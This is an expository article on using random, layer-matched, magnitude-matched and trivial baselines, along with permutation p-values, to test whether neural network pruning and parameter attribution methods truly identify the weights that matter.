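# Random and trivial baselines for testing which parameters of a neural network matter

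## What does it mean for a parameter to matter, and why compare with chance?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. Training sets the parameters by running the network on examples, measuring its error with a loss function, and shifting each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Most parameters are weights, which multiply a signal as it passes through the network, and people use the two words almost interchangeably. Since the late 1980s, researchers have looked for ways to tell which parameters a network needs. At first they wanted to delete the rest to make the network smaller, which is called pruning. Later they also wanted to correct a single fact, erase unwanted knowledge, or retrain only a small part of a model.

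Most of these methods give each parameter, or each group of parameters, an attribution score meant to measure how much it matters for some behaviour. These scores are easy to compute but hard to check, because nobody has a list of the parameters that truly matter. Researchers usually test them by changing the selected parameters, for instance by deleting the high-scoring weights to see whether the behaviour disappears. A random baseline makes the same change to an equal number of randomly chosen parameters. A trivial baseline chooses the parameters by a fixed rule that needs little or no analysis, such as taking the smallest weights.

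### Layers, blocks and masks

The basic unit of a network is the linear layer, which multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W to produce an output y = Wx. The entry Wᵢⱼ connects input j to output i, so a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. The numbers passed between layers, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

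Most current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words), and a list of numbers for each token passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has two main parts. The first, attention, brings in information from other tokens through several heads that run in parallel. Query, key and value projections prepare the input to the heads, and an output projection adds their results back to the token's numbers. The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately. An up-projection widens the token's list of numbers, a nonlinear function transforms it, and a down-projection returns it to its former width. Researchers also call a whole block a "layer", and this is usually what they mean when they remove layers from a language model.

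A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single large MLP with many small ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) studies two such models with 128 experts per layer, eight of which process each token.

A mask is a list of zeros and ones that records which parameters a method has selected. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, write a pruned network as f(x; M ⊙ W′), where M is the mask and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, so every weight with a zero in the mask becomes zero. The prime on W′ indicates that the surviving weights may have changed from their old values. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so four weights under the mask (1, 0, 1, 1) have a sparsity of 25%.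 In fine-tuning, where training continues on a new task, a one in the mask instead marks a weight that may change. Sung, Nair and Raffel (2021) use masks this way in *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, where "mask sparsity" is the share of weights that training updates, almost the opposite of the pruning term.

Pruning methods also differ in which weights they rank against each other. A method that ranks weights only within each layer can remove the same share from every layer. One that ranks them across the whole network may remove nearly all of one layer and almost none of another. A layer's keep-ratio is the share of its weights that remains. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights wherever they are, and structured pruning removes whole units such as neurons, attention heads or blocks.

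### How to score a weight

The most direct way to measure a weight's effect on a network is to set it to zero and see how much the loss changes. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) defines a parameter's importance this way, as the squared difference between the loss with and without it. For a model with seven billion weights, that means evaluating seven billion altered networks, and the result would still miss weights that matter only in combination. The common scores are substitutes that take less computation.

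Magnitude, |w|, is the oldest and simplest of these. A small weight adds little to the sum it belongs to, so deleting it should change little. Computing the score requires no data.

The first-order Taylor score estimates how much deleting a weight w would change the loss L. The gradient ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss as the weight changes. Deleting the weight changes it by −w, so if the loss were linear in w, it would change by −w · ∂L/∂w. The score is the size of that change, |w · ∂L/∂w|. Molchanov and colleagues square it, which doesn't change the ranking of individual weights. Training already computes the gradients, so the score takes little extra computation.

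Three invented weights show how far the two scores can disagree:

| Weight | Value | Gradient | Magnitude | First-order Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.1 | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Magnitude ranks the weights A, B, C, so someone who must delete one would delete C. The Taylor score ranks them B, C, A, so they would delete A. The table doesn't contain enough information to show which ranking is right. The Taylor score is a straight-line estimate, which holds only near a weight's present value, and deleting A moves it from 2.0 to zero. If the loss curves upward along that path with a second derivative of 0.5, the second-order term adds ½ · 0.5 · 2.0² = 1.0 to the loss. That is fifty times the first-order estimate, and magnitude's ranking of A would be correct. Yann LeCun and colleagues based their pruning method Optimal Brain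 Damage (1989) on this curvature term. But second derivatives take a lot of computation in large networks, as *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) notes in its short history of the scores, and many later methods use first-order gradients instead.

The squared-gradient score, or Fisher score, is the average of (∂ log p(y|x)/∂w)² over a set of examples, where p(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to output y for input x. It leaves out the weight's own value. In the strict version, y comes from the network's own predictions, while the common shortcut, the empirical Fisher, uses the correct answer from the data. Sung and colleagues justify the score by noting that if a weight shifts by a small amount δ, the network's output probabilities move by an amount proportional to δ² times the score. If the gradients in the table come from a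 single example, the scores for A, B and C are 0.0001, 0.16 and 1.0. This ranks the weights C, B, A, the reverse of their order by magnitude.

Squaring gradients before averaging them also changes the score. If a weight has a gradient of +1 on one example and −1 on the next, the average is zero, so its Taylor score is zero if one averages first, but its Fisher score is 1. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) use w²F/2 for pruning, where F is the Fisher score, because deleting a weight shifts it by its full magnitude. They use F alone to choose which weights to train.

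*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Wanda, which scores each weight by multiplying its magnitude by the size of its input: Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂. The second factor is the square root of the summed squares of input j over a sample of text. If a neuron has weights of 0.1 and 1 with inputs of 50 and 1, the small weight contributes 5 to the output and the large one contributes 1, yet magnitude pruning would delete the small one. Inputs can differ this much in large language models, where a few activations are about a hundred times larger than the typical one. Wanda compares each weight only with others that feed the same output, and deletes the same share of each group.

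All of these scores are approximations that treat each weight separately. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IGU-LoRA*, object that |w · ∂L/∂w| captures only the current slope, and that it can vanish where a nonlinear function has gone flat, even if the weight has contributed a lot. They instead average the gradient along a path from zero to the weight's actual value. They took this idea from integrated gradients, an input attribution method. Input attribution traces one output back to the words or pixels of one input, whereas parameter attribution traces a behaviour to numbers inside the network that stay the same for every input.

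### Three claims in one phrase

Suppose someone reports that a group of weights matters for a model's recall of the fact that Paris is in France. They may mean that deleting the weights makes the model worse at giving the answer, that the weights store the fact, or that these weights are the best ones to alter to change the answer. People easily move from one of these claims to another, even though evidence for one can be worthless for the next.

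Deleting a parameter can make a model get a fact wrong even if the parameter doesn't store that fact. In *BERT Busters* (2021), disabling fewer than 0.001% of the weights in BERT-type language models badly degraded their predictions. Those weights rescale signals throughout the network, so without them a model would presumably fail on Paris, along with nearly everything else. Even when deletion removes only one fact, the deleted parameters may not store it. Bandarkar and colleagues made correct answers to particular questions disappear by switching off experts, but they caution that those experts may only support some step in retrieving the fact.

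The opposite mistake is to conclude that a part had no role because deleting it did no harm. Bandarkar and colleagues found that switching off experts sometimes corrected wrong answers, and they interpreted this as a sign that the model can reach an answer in more than one way. If so, a part may contribute to an answer even though other parts can replace it when it is removed.

The place where a network stores something can also differ from the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, estimated where a language model held individual facts and found that the estimates hardly predicted where an edit would succeed. One of the editing methods they tested, ROME, rewrites the down-projection of an MLP chosen in advance. They point out that a successful edit at a suspected location doesn't show whether edits work better where the localization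 is stronger, whether editing there was necessary, or whether another location would have worked better. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion for truthfulness. They found that carefully optimised changes to randomly chosen attention heads often worked as well as changes to the heads that a localization method had picked.

Magnitude, the Taylor score and Wanda estimate the effect of deleting a weight, while the plain Fisher score estimates the effect of changing it slightly. None of the scores above measures storage. The Fisher score is more relevant to choosing where to intervene, but a very sensitive weight may be a poor target if changing it disturbs much else.

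### Why the comparison needs chance

Damage to a language model is usually measured by perplexity on text the model has not trained on. Perplexity is calculated by averaging the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token that actually came next, then raising e to the negative of that average. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and 1 would be perfect prediction.

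A pruned network's performance depends on which weights were deleted and on any repair made afterwards. One-shot removal means deleting the weights and testing the network as it stands. Repair is any later adjustment, such as retraining the whole network or refitting the remaining weights. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (Wagner, Roux and colleagues, 2025) separates the choice of mask from the repair. Its simplest form of refitting takes a layer's weights W and a sample of its inputs X, holds the mask M fixed, and looks for new weights Ŵ that minimize ‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖², so that the pruned layer's outputs stay close to the old ones. Refitting larger pieces together, such as a whole block, gave better results. With half its weights removed, the language model LLaMA-3-8B had a perplexity of 9.14 under one-shot removal and 7.68 after refitting. Wanda includes no repair, while SparseGPT, the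 method the Wanda paper compares it with, updates the remaining weights as it prunes. A lower perplexity for SparseGPT may therefore come partly from the repair.

Networks often keep working after large parts of them are removed. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), deleting any single layer of a transformer except the first barely raised perplexity. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), accuracy held up until 20% to 55% of the layers were gone, depending on the model, and then dropped to chance.

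Every pruning method fails once sparsity is high enough. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) reports that LLaMA-2-7B pruned with Wanda had a perplexity of 6.92 at 50% sparsity, 77 at 70% and 6,477 at 90%. With magnitude pruning, perplexity was about 110,000 at 80% sparsity and 48,000 at 90%. Both are worse than a uniform guess over the model's 32,000 tokens, and the network with half as many weights left scored better, so perplexity no longer ranks the pruned networks meaningfully at these sparsities. The same sparsity also affects models differently. In *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026), magnitude pruning at 60% sparsity raised perplexity to about 3,700 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but only to 8.2 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

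This makes a result hard to interpret on its own. If a method deletes the weights it scores lowest and the network still works, the method may have found the dispensable weights, or the network may be able to lose that many weights of any kind. If the method deletes the weights it scores highest and the network fails, those weights may have been essential, or the network may fail whenever it loses that many. Deleting a random set of the same size, with the same repair afterwards (if any), helps separate these explanations. If the random deletion has the same effect, the result is no evidence that the scores identify which weights matter.

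Removing the selected parts of a model sometimes does far more damage than removing random ones. When Bandarkar and colleagues switched off the experts they had identified for a question, their two models lost 48.0% and 35.5% of the answers they had previously got right. With random sets of the same size switched off, the models lost 5.0% and 4.4%, so the number of missing experts explains little of the damage. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five selected attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6, compared with about 6 for five random heads. The standard deviation for the random heads was nearly as large as the drop itself, so a single random selection may be misleading.

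In other cases, a random choice does nearly as well. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) found that when pruning removed whole units from the language model BERT, random subnetworks were almost as good as those selected for importance. Across 81 papers, Blalock and colleagues found that many methods beat random pruning when they removed a lot of the network, but not always when they removed little of it.

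A method may take most of its weights from a single layer, or favour large ones. A random draw of the same size from the whole network would then differ from the method's selection in more than the scores. Bandarkar and colleagues partly controlled for this by drawing their random experts only from the layers their own method could choose from.

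## What does each random or trivial baseline rule out?

Besides matching the number of parameters the method selects, researchers can make a random selection match the share taken from each layer, the kind of matrix, or the magnitude of the weights. Each match rules out another explanation for the method's success. Researchers also run tests that change something other than the selection, such as the data used to compute the scores.

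| Baseline | What it shares with the tested method | Explanation it excludes if the method does better |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | Number of parameters | Any selection of this size would do |
| Layer-matched random | Number taken from each layer | The method only found a good split between layers |
| Random within a module type | Number, and one kind of matrix | That kind of matrix is what matters |
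| Matched by magnitude or norm | Number, matrix and approximate size | The method only picks large or small weights |
| Disjoint random | Number, but no parameters in common | Other parameters would do just as well |
| Redrawn weights | The mask | The mask works with any starting values |
| Corrupted data | The scoring formula and the network | The scores owe nothing to the data |
| Inverted scores | The scores, in reverse order | The ranking is unrelated to importance |

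### Splitting the credit between layers and weights

A uniform random baseline controls only for the number of parameters selected. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) give every weight a random score between 0 and 1 and remove the lowest-scoring weights, which prunes about the same share of each layer. They regard this as the minimum baseline that any new method should beat.

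Another random baseline measures how many randomly chosen parameters must be removed to do as much damage as removing the ones the method selects. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for "keystone neurons", their name for rows or columns of weight matrices that respond strongly to very different prompts. Switching off 90 of them in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reduced its scores on four benchmarks to zero, while random removal took about 144,000 neurons to do the same. This rules out the number of neurons removed as the explanation, but the position of those 90 neurons or the size of their weights could still explain the collapse.

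Position often matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. A network has two layers, A with 1,000 weights and B with 9,000, and a pruning method keeps 500 from each. A uniform random choice of 1,000 weights keeps about a tenth of each layer. After identical training, the networks reach these accuracies:

| Selection (invented figures) | Kept from A | Kept from B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
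| Method | 500 | 500 | 91.0 |
| Uniform random | about 100 | about 900 | 84.0 |
| Layer-matched random | 500 | 500 | 90.8 |

The method beats the uniform baseline by 7.0 points. The layer-matched baseline ignores the scores within each layer and still recovers 6.8 of those points, so they come from how the method splits the weights between layers. The choice of individual weights adds only the remaining 0.2 points, which could be due to chance in a single random draw. The method may still be useful for finding a good split, but the result gives almost no support to the claim that it found the weights that matter.

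The usual way to make a layer-matched draw is to take the method's mask and shuffle its zeros and ones within each layer. Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) call this layerwise rearranging in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*. They found that several methods that prune before training do no better with their original masks than with shuffled ones. A bad split of the kept weights across layers can also ruin a random baseline. Su and colleagues varied this split while choosing weights at random within each layer. With 98% of the weights removed, the image classifier VGG19 reached 92.45% accuracy when deeper layers kept smaller shares and 87.22% when they kept larger ones. For another classifier, ResNet32, the figures were 89.10% and 10%, which is the accuracy of guessing among the ten classes.

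A random mask that keeps the same number of weights in each layer can still arrange them differently within the layer. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) introduced SynFlow, which scores a weight by the combined strength of all the paths that run through it. Frankle and colleagues found that SynFlow pruned away 31% of the channels (the neurons of an image network) in ResNet-20, and that shuffling the mask within layers cut this to 1%. So if a shuffled mask performs differently from the original, the cause may be the loss of whole neurons rather than which individual weights were removed.

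### When a random draw is unfairly weak

At high sparsity, a random draw can fail for reasons that have little to do with importance. Tanaka and colleagues describe layer collapse, in which pruning removes every weight of one layer although other layers still have weights to spare. In a network where every signal must pass through that layer, the output no longer depends on the input, and no amount of training helps. (A transformer block adds its result to a running total, so emptying one block doesn't cut the network in this way.)

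Uniform random pruning removes the same share of weights from every layer on average, so the smallest layer is the most likely to lose all of its weights. Suppose someone keeps only ten of the 10,000 weights in the invented network. The chance that all ten lie in layer B is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so roughly a third of uniform draws would leave the other layer empty and disconnect the network. A method that keeps five weights in each layer would beat the average uniform draw even if it picked those weights at random.

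Proposed methods also collapse, but in different layers. Before training, magnitude pruning empties the widest layers first, and gradient-based scores first empty the layers with the most weights. Layer matching can't correct for this, because a random draw with the method's per-layer sparsities has the same empty layer. *Connectivity Matters* (Vysogorets and Kempe, 2021) reports this on VGG-19 with SNIP, which applies the first-order Taylor score before training. SNIP and its layer-matched counterpart both disconnected early, and a tie between two disconnected networks is no evidence about the scores. The risk is small at more moderate sparsities, where Frankle and colleagues never saw a random draw disconnect a network in their experiments.

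A network can also stay connected while most of its remaining weights do nothing. If a neuron has lost all its outgoing weights, its incoming weights no longer affect the output, but an ordinary count of remaining weights still includes them. Vysogorets and Kempe call the usual measure direct sparsity. Their alternative, effective sparsity, is the share of weights that pruning has removed or cut off from the input or the output. In their example, pruning removes 11 of 21 connections, and five of the remaining ten are cut off from the input or the output. The direct compression is 21/10 = 2.1 and the effective compression is 21/5 = 4.2.

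The gap can be much larger. LeNet-300-100 is a small network for reading handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, and ten outputs. It has about 266,000 weights, so removing 99% at random leaves about 2,660. Vysogorets and Kempe found that the effective compression was about 1,000-fold instead of 100-fold, and rough arithmetic shows why:

1. The last layer has 1,000 weights and keeps about 10, so only about 10 of the 100 neurons in the second hidden layer still reach an output.
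2. Each of those 10 keeps about 3 of its 300 incoming weights, which connect it to about 30 neurons in the first hidden layer altogether.
3. Each of those 30 keeps about 8 of its 784 incoming weights, or about 235 in total.

That leaves about 275 working weights, a tenth of the nominal number. SynFlow avoids this gap because it gives a score of zero to any weight that isn't on a complete path, then removes that weight in the next round of pruning. At equal direct sparsity, SynFlow is therefore compared with a random network that has about a tenth as many working weights.

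The remedy is to compare networks at equal effective sparsity. To find the working weights, Vysogorets and Kempe replace every weight by its absolute value, feed the network an input of all ones, and check which weights lie on a path that carries signal. They then use binary search to find how many weights to remove to reach the target effective sparsity. On LeNet-300-100, SynFlow clearly beats SNIP at equal direct sparsity but does worse at equal effective sparsity. The correction matters less for convolutional image networks, where several weights connect each pair of channels and random pruning seldom removes all of them.

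### Matching the type and size of the weights

Even within one layer, weights have different functions. A method that selects mostly down-projections may do well because down-projections matter more than, for example, query projections. Ji and colleagues tested this by switching off random neurons in one type of projection at a time, using as many as they had keystone neurons. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.713 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, before the neurons were switched off and between 0.702 and 0.718 afterward, whichever type they chose. So no type of projection is fragile enough to explain a fall to zero. A stricter control would match the keystone neurons' own mixture of layers and types.

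Weight size is harder to rule out as an explanation. The first-order Taylor score multiplies a weight by its gradient, so it favours large weights, and deleting a large weight is a bigger change than deleting one of the ordinary weights that make up most of a uniform draw. Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, found that layer matching already brings the weights left by random masks closer in size to those left by SNIP before training. They measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the values of one distribution must shift to turn it into another. In a small digit classifier, the average distance from SNIP was 0.0083 for layer-matched masks and 0.0437 for uniform ones.

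In a trained model, the size of a neuron's weights can account for much of its apparent importance. Ji and colleagues switched off the neurons with the largest norms (overall weight size) instead of the keystone neurons, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the mathematics test MATH500 fell from 0.748 to 0.108. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 0.688, while switching off the keystone neurons lowered it to zero. With only the random baseline, nearly all of the damage would have seemed specific to keystone neurons. Perplexity separates the high-norm neurons from the keystone neurons more clearly. On ordinary web text, it rose from 12.42 to 14.55 without the high-norm neurons and to 18,824 without the keystone neurons.

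A stricter design matches the size of the weights directly. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, searched for weights behind factual sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give up a correct answer because the user believes a wrong one. They set 1,000 weights to zero in a model with billions. For the control, they sorted the weights of each matrix into ten equally large groups by absolute value, then randomly drew from each group as many unselected weights as their method had selected there. Llama-3.1-8B yielded to the user on 57.4% of the test questions before any deletion, 37.5% after the targeted deletion, and 57.4% after the matched random deletion.

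Drawing the same number of random weights from the same matrices and size groups rules out number, matrix and approximate size as explanations. The size match is loose, however. In a matrix of 16.8 million weights, the top group holds 1.68 million, and a method biased toward extreme values may select only the largest of them. *DV-Lens* (2026), which intervenes on whole columns of weight matrices, uses a finer match. It replaces each chosen column with another from the same matrix whose norm ranks within 5% of the original, and it discards any comparison in which the norms differ by more than 2.5%. On average, the interventions succeeded in 30.82% of cases for the chosen columns and 3.13% for the matched ones. Each comparison used a single random draw, but the averages cover 144 settings.

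### When a random draw is unfairly strong

A random draw from the whole pool can include parameters that the method also chose. If the method selects a share p of the pool, a random selection of the same size will contain, on average, a share p of the method's choices. The thousand weights of Shapira and colleagues are about one in ten million, so overlap hardly matters there. It matters a lot when a method selects 40% of a model's experts, because the random baseline then includes, on average, 40% of those same experts.

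Suppose that a method selects a fraction p of the pool, that the selected parameters contribute a on average and the others b, and that these contributions add up. A random draw from the full pool then contributes pa + (1 − p)b per parameter on average, so the method leads it by (1 − p)(a − b). A disjoint draw, which excludes the selected parameters, contributes b on average, so the method leads it by a − b. With p = 0.4, a five-point lead over the disjoint baseline corresponds to a three-point lead over the full-pool baseline.

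The disjoint baseline is also biased, since it compares the method with the parameters it didn't select and not with chance. If a method chose the worst parameters, a disjoint draw would do better than a random draw from the full pool. Once a method selects more than half of the pool, no disjoint set of equal size exists. Using both baselines avoids relying on either bias. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (Marsili, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used both when choosing experts to fine-tune. In one of its three subjects, the disjoint draw did better than the full-pool draw, so contributions don't always add up as the model assumes.

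### Keeping the selection and changing something else

Some tests keep the mask but change the weights. After a method has chosen which weights to keep in an untrained network, the tester draws new starting values for them from the same distribution and trains as usual. If accuracy doesn't change, the mask's usefulness didn't depend on the particular values used to choose it. Su and colleagues use a milder version that shuffles the surviving values among the surviving positions in each layer. When they applied it to a trained ResNet32 with 90% of its weights removed, accuracy after retraining fell from 94.14% to 92.38%, so the values in their original positions did carry useful information. Both tests require training afterwards, because redrawing the weights of a finished language model without retraining would destroy it whatever the mask.

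Other tests change the data used to compute the scores. Su and colleagues gave the training images random labels and scrambled the pixels of each image separately, computed the scores on this corrupted data, then trained the pruned network on the real images. If it performs as well as a network pruned with real data, the scores can't have depended on what the images showed, though they may still reflect something about the network, such as the sizes of its layers. The test doesn't apply to scores like magnitude that never use data. Some researchers go further and randomise the whole network.

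Selecting weights with real data from a different task is a subtler control. Shapira and colleagues repeated their selection with new examples of sycophancy and recovered 70–85% of the same weights. When they selected weights for a model's readiness to believe reliable sources, about a third of the thousand selected weights were also in the sycophancy set. Two random selections would share only about 0.0001 of a weight on average, so almost any two selections that both favour large weights would overlap more than that. A selection for recalling facts is a more informative comparison, and it overlapped far less with the sycophancy set.

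Inverting the scores means removing the supposedly most important weights first. If the ranking is right, the network should do worse than when the least important weights are removed first. Frankle and colleagues found that it did for magnitude, SNIP and SynFlow. GraSP is meant to keep the weights that help gradients flow through the network, but accuracy was the same in either order, which undermines the reasoning behind the method.

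Passing the inversion test is weaker evidence than failing it. Inversion also reverses how the remaining weights are split between layers, so a method can pass because the inverted mask leaves too few weights in some layer, even if the method chooses weights within each layer no better than chance. SNIP passed the inversion test in the same experiments in which shuffling its masks within layers did no harm.

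### Trivial rules and training from scratch

A method that beats every random draw may still find only what a simpler rule would find. Comparing the method with trivial rules tests for this. The most common trivial rule removes the weights with the smallest magnitude.

However, magnitude is not a neutral choice before training, because standard initialization gives wider layers smaller weights, and the rule therefore prunes a larger share of them. Frankle and colleagues removed this difference by initializing every layer's weights with the same variance. Magnitude pruning then took an equal share from each layer, as random pruning does, and its accuracy fell.

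For removing whole blocks from a language model, the corresponding baseline is to remove the last ones. If an importance score mostly selects late blocks for removal, comparing it with this baseline shows whether the score adds anything beyond depth.

Other rules set how many weights each layer keeps and choose which ones at random. The simplest removes an equal share from every layer. A variant called Uniform+ keeps the first convolutional layer whole and removes at most 80% of the last layer. Vysogorets and Kempe propose a rule that compresses larger layers more: a layer with m weights shrinks by a factor of Fm + 1, where F is a single number chosen to reach the desired total. In the invented two-layer network, keeping 1,000 weights requires F ≈ 0.00154, which leaves about 394 weights in A and 606 in B. Calculating this split doesn't require running a pruning method. In their experiments,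 random pruning with this split was almost indistinguishable from random pruning with SynFlow's, which takes much more computation. A method whose only merit is its split between layers should therefore be compared with a rule of this kind.

Training an ordinary small network from scratch, with as many weights as the pruned network has left, tests whether the large network was needed at all. If the small network does equally well, pruning preserved nothing that a small network couldn't learn by itself. The pruned network has already benefited from the large network's training, so the small network needs a comparable amount of training for a fair comparison.

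### The oracle as an upper bound

A random baseline measures how well one can do without information about which weights matter, and the gap between it and an oracle baseline is the most that such information could add. Suppose that in the invented example an oracle kept 500 weights from each layer and reached 91.2. The layer-matched draw reached 90.8, so no method using that split could beat chance by more than 0.4 points.

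A true oracle would have to try every possible mask. There are already 184,756 ways to choose 10 weights out of 20, so researchers use substitutes. Frankle and colleagues train the full network, remove the smallest weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and train again. The mask therefore contains information from the end of training, which is unavailable to any method that prunes at the start.

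Substitutes of this kind aren't strict upper bounds. Marsili and colleagues built a "privileged oracle" that chose experts by how often they were active on the current subject minus how often they were active on the others, including subjects the model hadn't yet trained on. The oracle averaged 56.9% accuracy, against 56.5% for their own method, which needed no examples. In mathematics, the oracle scored lower than their method, 63.0% against 64.3%.

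An oracle may also optimise the wrong quantity. In pruning, "oracle" often means the mask with the lowest training loss immediately after removal, but the goal is usually high accuracy after retraining. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) tests the connection by pruning networks in many ways and comparing each one's loss before retraining with its test performance afterwards. It treats the oracle as valid only if the rank correlation between the two losses is above 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1, with a p-value below 5%.

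## How is a fair comparison run and read?

In the invented two-layer network, the pruning method reached 91.0% accuracy, 0.2 points higher than a single layer-matched random draw. The tester needs many more draws to tell whether that lead is luck, and has to make several decisions before seeing any results.

### What to decide in advance

The first step is to state the claim being tested, because the rest of the design depends on it. If someone claims that their scores find the individual weights a network needs, the baseline should be individual weights picked at random, and the same rule applies to neurons, heads or blocks. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* applies this rule to a small network that forecasts stock-market volatility. It uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits the activations into features called latents. The baseline for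 a single latent is another latent chosen at random, and the baseline for an interaction between two latents is a set of 300 random pairs.

Before seeing the results, the tester also fixes the budget (how many parameters each selection contains) and the metric, because the choice of metric can determine which method wins. On the image classifier ResNet-18, Blalock and colleagues found that ranking weights across the whole network gave higher accuracy than ranking them within layers when both networks kept the same number of weights, but lower accuracy when both needed the same number of multiplications and additions.

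A model's measured accuracy depends on the question format and the scoring software. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, followed the same questions before and after pruning. Heavily pruned language models often still chose the right option in a multiple-choice test but failed to produce the answer when they had to write it out. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, rescored the same outputs from a model, changing only the rule that extracts the final answer, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 0.232 to 0.566.

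The baseline should be as strict as the claim requires. A claim about individual weights should be tested against at least a random set with the same number of weights from each layer. If the score tends to be higher for large weights, the random set should also match the selected weights in magnitude. If the claim is only that a method produces a good small network, uniform random pruning and a few trivial rules may be enough.

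A baseline is useless if everything beats it. *PhysSAE* (2026) looks for physical concepts inside networks trained to solve equations. Shuffling each concept's values across the points of a grid was too weak a control, because it destroys their smoothness, and every concept passed easily. The paper instead compares each network with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes randomised networks as a general control for explanations of neural networks, including circuits.

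### Counting the random draws

Suppose the tester now draws 99 layer-matched masks and trains each pruned network in the same way as the method's. Their average accuracy is 90.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and three of them reach 91.0% or more. With n random draws, of which b do at least as well as the method, the p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(n + 1).

Here the p-value is (1 + 3)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. This calculation requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the scores contain no useful information beyond the split between layers, the method's mask is effectively another random mask and is equally likely to finish in any of the 100 places, so its chance of finishing in the top four is 4%.

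The formula also limits how low the p-value can go with few draws. With 19 draws, the lowest possible p-value is 1/20 = 0.05, which occurs when the method beats all of them. With five draws, the minimum is 1/6, or about 0.17. A method that beats five random draws by a huge margin may well be better than chance, but the evidence for that comes from the size of the margin and assumptions about how random results vary, not from the ranking.

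People often compute b/n instead, which leaves out the method's own mask. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) showed that this makes false positives more common. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, a useless method passes if zero or one draw matches it, which happens with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves the corrected formula and notes that b/n becomes correct once the method's own mask is added to the random ones.

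A percentile threshold can have the same problem. For most of its equations, *PhysSAE* uses 20 comparison networks and counts a result as a success if it exceeds their 95th percentile. With the usual percentile interpolation, that threshold lies between the two highest of the 20 values, so a result can pass with one comparison network above it. The formula also gives 2/21 in that case.

The error matters more when someone runs many tests. If they test each of a model's 1,000 attention heads against 99 random draws, and no head has any special role, about ten heads will beat all their draws by luck. The wrong formula gives those ten a p-value of zero, which passes any correction for multiple testing. The right formula gives them 0.01. A simple correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so a head would need a p-value of 0.00005 to pass, which requires at least 19,999 draws.

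Trying several versions of a method and reporting the best is also multiple testing. If ten versions were no better than ten independent random masks, the chance that at least one would score in the top 5% of random masks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. One remedy is to choose the version on separate data and test it once. Another is to compare the best version with the best of equally many random masks. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) takes the second approach. It searches many features for the one whose activation differs most between two groups, then repeats the search 200 times with shuffled group labels. The largest difference was 31.55 with the real labels. The largest difference in each shuffled search averaged 1.43, and none of the 200 reached 31.55.

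Labels can also be shuffled within matched pairs. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), each of 99 trials swaps the labels "high" and "low" within each matched pair with probability one half. None of the trials equalled the real result, so p = 0.01. Where there were no suitable pairs, the study records the target as untestable and gives no p-value.

When there are few units to choose from, a tester can try every combination instead of drawing at random. For example, there are only 28 ways to remove two blocks from a network of eight. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/28, or about 0.036.

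### Tuning both sides

If the network is retrained after pruning, its accuracy depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. In *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023) retested a 2017 method that removes the filters (groups of weights in an image network) with the smallest total magnitude. The original retraining lasted 20 epochs, or passes through the data, at a learning rate of 0.001. With 90 epochs and a starting rate of 0.01, the method reached 75.24% accuracy on the image benchmark ImageNet and made the ResNet-50 network 2.31 times faster, compared with published figures of 74.50% and 1.82 times for the first-order Taylor method.

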